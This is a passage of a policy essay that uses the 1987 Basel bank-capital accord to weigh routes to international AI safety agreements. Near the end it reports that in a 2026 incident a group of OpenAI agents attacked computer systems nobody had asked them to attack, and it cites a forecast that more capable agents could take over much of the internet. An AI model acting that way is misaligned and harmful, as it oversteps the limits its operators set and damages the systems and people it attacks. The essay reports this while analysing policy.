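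The accord used capital, which supervisors could count, as a rough guide to the danger of a bank failing, rather than measuring that danger directly. AI regulators could likewise count the computation a developer uses for training, the outside tests it allows or the incidents it reports. Computation is the easiest to put into a rule, but developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount. If their efficiency doubled every year, then after three years the permitted amount would be enough to train a model as capable as one that would have needed eight times as much at the start.

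In January 1987 the United States and Britain had a method for measuring bank capital but had not set a minimum. Officials could choose a minimum for AI safety now, but they lack a method of measurement that would make it meaningful. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found the same gap in OpenAI's June plan for federal rules, which was fairly specific about overriding other laws but much vaguer about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing.

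### Rules and regulators at home

The United States and Britain found it easier to agree in 1986 because both were already rewriting their capital rules. Neither has a settled law on frontier AI today, so neither would have to give one up.

The leading American companies have also accepted a common outline. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees all three. Banks manage risk in much the same way, and another country could adopt this structure fairly easily.

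But the AI industry accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Anthropic has gone further than the accord by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Six staff from the evaluator METR received near-employee access in October, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few people and close social ties to AI company staff, and that Anthropic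 can take away any authority METR has.

Gyges is right about authority. A bank examiner can inspect a bank without being invited, and the Federal Reserve can order the bank to act on the examiner's findings. METR can usefully embarrass a company by publishing its disagreement, but it cannot make the company change anything.

Governments could fix this more easily than the measurement problem, because they would need only a domestic law, like the one Congress passed on bank capital in 1983. Until Congress passes a similar law for AI, American negotiators can offer other governments little more than the companies' promises.

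### Could China play Japan's part?

The United States and Britain needed Japan to join them in 1987 because Japanese banks could otherwise have undercut American and British ones. China's AI companies could do the same to companies bound by an AI safety standard. Japan's Ministry of Finance already wanted its banks to hold more capital, and there are some signs that China's leaders also want limits on AI. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), President Xi said on a visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

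The two governments agreed at that summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The American think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. It notes that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

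It is harder to see what the United States could offer. Letting Japanese banks count 45% of their hidden reserves mattered a lot to Japan, and the Americans gave up little by agreeing to it. China would probably most like advanced chips, but these would also help its military. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". This may be sensible for other reasons, but China would have to accept limits while it remains short of chips.

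Cheating would also be more dangerous. Japan overstated its banks' capital in the 1990s, and the United States could tolerate this because Japan was an ally and the main victims were Japanese. A secret AI project could give a military rival a lasting advantage, so both sides would want much better verification than the Basel Committee had.

### Is it more profitable to stay out?

Staying outside the accord became less attractive as more countries adopted it. Wider adoption of the European tax on interest, by contrast, would have made staying out more profitable.

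An invented example shows how a two-state agreement on AI could succeed or fail. Suppose five states each have one AI company and a market worth 20, and each company starts with a fifth of every market. If a state accepts a safety limit, its company's products become less capable. The company then loses half its sales wherever it competes with unrestricted rivals, and those rivals share the lost sales. The table shows the sales of a company whose state does not accept the limit.

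| Other states that accept the limit | All markets open | Complying states buy only from each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 16 |
| 3 | 35 | 14 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 |

If the last state also accepts the limit, no company has unrestricted rivals and each sells 20 again. Joining would therefore reduce the last company's sales by 40 if markets are open, but raise them by 8 if markets are closed. The example leaves out the harm to customers in the closed markets, who can no longer buy the most capable products. This harm would tempt governments to reopen those markets.

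AI in 2026 is closer to the open column. The House chairmen found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Companies do care about some risks. Running a model on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the chance of sending customers' data to China. But a bank that lends to a weak bank may lose its own money, while a company that uses an unsafe model may bear little of the harm the model does to others. Governments could change this by making companies liable for damage done by uncertified models they use, which would give those companies their own reason to ask for a certificate.

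Military advantage also grows when rivals hold back, and closing markets does not reduce it. But a state must be able to control a very powerful AI to gain from being the only one to build it. If its leaders think they would probably lose control, they have little reason to keep racing after others stop. Incentives therefore depend on how dangerous governments believe AI is, and a serious incident could quickly change those beliefs.

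### The United States and Britain

An agreement between the United States and Britain would most closely resemble their 1987 agreement. Their AI institutes have already tested models together. The two governments could agree on what developers must disclose, what access evaluators need and which incidents developers must report, and Britain could take the agreed rules to the G20 in 2027. Most leading developers are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London, so the two governments could apply the rules to many of the most important companies.

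Britain would bring less to an AI agreement than it did to the 1987 banking agreement, when it had London's financial market. In AI it offers mainly expertise and diplomacy, and the United States could regulate most of the leading companies without it.

The main obstacle is that a US–UK agreement would not include China. The Chinese developer Zhipu needed about five months to match one dangerous American capability. If that lag is typical, and a common rule delayed American and British developers by a year, Chinese developers would catch up before the year was over. The lag may be longer in other areas, and Chinese progress might also slow down if it depends on copying American models. The two countries could probably accept requirements that delay their companies by a few weeks, such as audits and incident reports, much more easily than a long delay.

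### The United States and China

The United States and China could be a true core group of two, because between them they have nearly all of the leading developers, including the makers of the best downloadable models. If both restricted their companies, developers elsewhere could not soon undercut them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose such an agreement. A coalition led by the two countries would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. The proposal relies heavily on verification because the two sides do not trust each other.

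That lack of trust is the main obstacle. Each government would have to show a military rival that it was keeping its promise without revealing its companies' methods, and neither has shown it is ready to do so. So far they have agreed only to talk and to report incidents to each other. Of the four groups, this one would reduce the danger most if it worked, but it also looks furthest from a binding agreement.

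### The United States and the chip-making states

Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they need, and the Netherlands and Japan supply essential machinery. If these states and the United States allowed chip sales only to developers that met a safety standard, they could influence companies everywhere, including American companies, which are among the largest buyers. Chips are also physical goods, so officials can count and track them more easily than software.

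The group could offer rewards as well as threats. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, takes President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech as a model. Eisenhower used the American lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses while trying to reduce the risks. O'Keefe thinks the United States and its democratic allies could use their lead in AI in a similar way.

Most plans for such a coalition, however, aim to give democracies an advantage over authoritarian states. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that democracies across the AI supply chain should form a coalition to outcompete these states. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a strategy of denying them chips, building military superiority, and then offering them a share of AI's benefits if they stop competing.

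The main obstacle is that chips can reward compliance only if a country that complies can buy them. If the coalition refuses to sell to China whatever China does, it gives up its best means of persuading China to comply. The Toda Peace Institute objects that rules written to exclude others weaken the democracies' claim to be legitimate rule-makers, and that a danger this large extends beyond any one coalition. A chip embargo against China also would not make American models safer. To do that, the coalition would have to impose the same conditions on its own companies, which would make their governments much less eager to join.

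### The European Union through its market

The European Union could begin without a partner because it already has a binding AI law and a market of about 450 million people. If a developer finds it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere than to run a separate version for Europe, European requirements could spread without negotiation. Documents and test results that a company prepares for EU regulators would also be useful to regulators elsewhere.

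This would be the California effect that carmakers experienced. Genschel and Plümper add that the effect can stop partway if staying out remains attractive, as it may with AI.

The main obstacle is that the EU controls what companies sell in Europe, while the greatest danger may come from models they use elsewhere. A developer could delay or skip the European release of its best model and keep using it for research in California. That model could still attack European computers, whereas a car does not pollute California's air unless someone drives it there. The EU also postponed its bank trading rules to protect its banks from American competition, and it might postpone AI rules to protect its AI companies. It can probably do more to promote disclosure and testing than to limit the most powerful models.

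### Could a weak standard be worse than none?

A weak common standard could replace stronger national ones. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* about a draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in October, which would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

A standard that sets a floor avoids this problem. Suppose three states have rules with strictness of 10, 0 and 0. A common floor of 4 gives 10, 4 and 4, so nobody is worse protected. If every state must use exactly 4, the strictest state drops from 10 to 4. That could still be an improvement if the danger comes mainly from the two states that had no rules, but it would be a serious loss if the strict state has most of the dangerous developers. The accord was a floor, so West Germany could keep its stricter definition of capital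 at home.

A weak standard can also make people feel safer than they are, as Japanese banks' reported capital ratios did in the 1990s, and a floor does not prevent that. METR's October review shows how this could happen with AI. The reviewers thought the risk was low mostly because the models had limited abilities, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. If a regulator had only certified the company as low-risk, the public would not have known that the judgment depended on those limits.

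Regulators could reduce the danger by publishing the reasons for each judgement and reviewing it whenever a company builds a more capable model. They could also start with duties that inspectors can check, such as reporting incidents and admitting auditors, and avoid declaring any model safe until they have a better way to tell. A weak standard like this would probably be better than none, as long as countries could still set stricter rules.

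### Would there be time to correct mistakes?

Bank regulators learned from failures, revising the accord after sixteen years and again after the 2008 crisis. In the meantime, governments could repair much of the damage with public money.

That may not be possible with AI. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, though they did little damage. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and his own company, Anthropic, has not slowed down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

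The Basel timetable looks very slow at that pace. The final accord came two years after the Americans first approached Britain, and banks had until the end of 1992 to comply, six and a half years after that first approach. If AI now advances twice as fast as it used to, it would progress as much in two years of talks as it once did in four, and as much in the full six and a half years as it once did in thirteen.

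This is a good reason not to rely on fixing a standard after it fails. It is a weaker reason not to start with a small group, because small groups can be much faster, as in the US–UK talks, which took three months.

If the worst harm would be irreversible, some rules also have to apply before a company trains or uses a model, not only before it sells it. Companies and governments are likely to resist these rules most, because they would have to give up something valuable before anyone had proved the danger. Governments could at least decide in advance who may halt a company's work after a serious incident, so they don't have to negotiate during one. The new channel between Washington and Beijing would be much more useful if the officials at both ends had that power. Congress has not yet given it to any American AI regulator.
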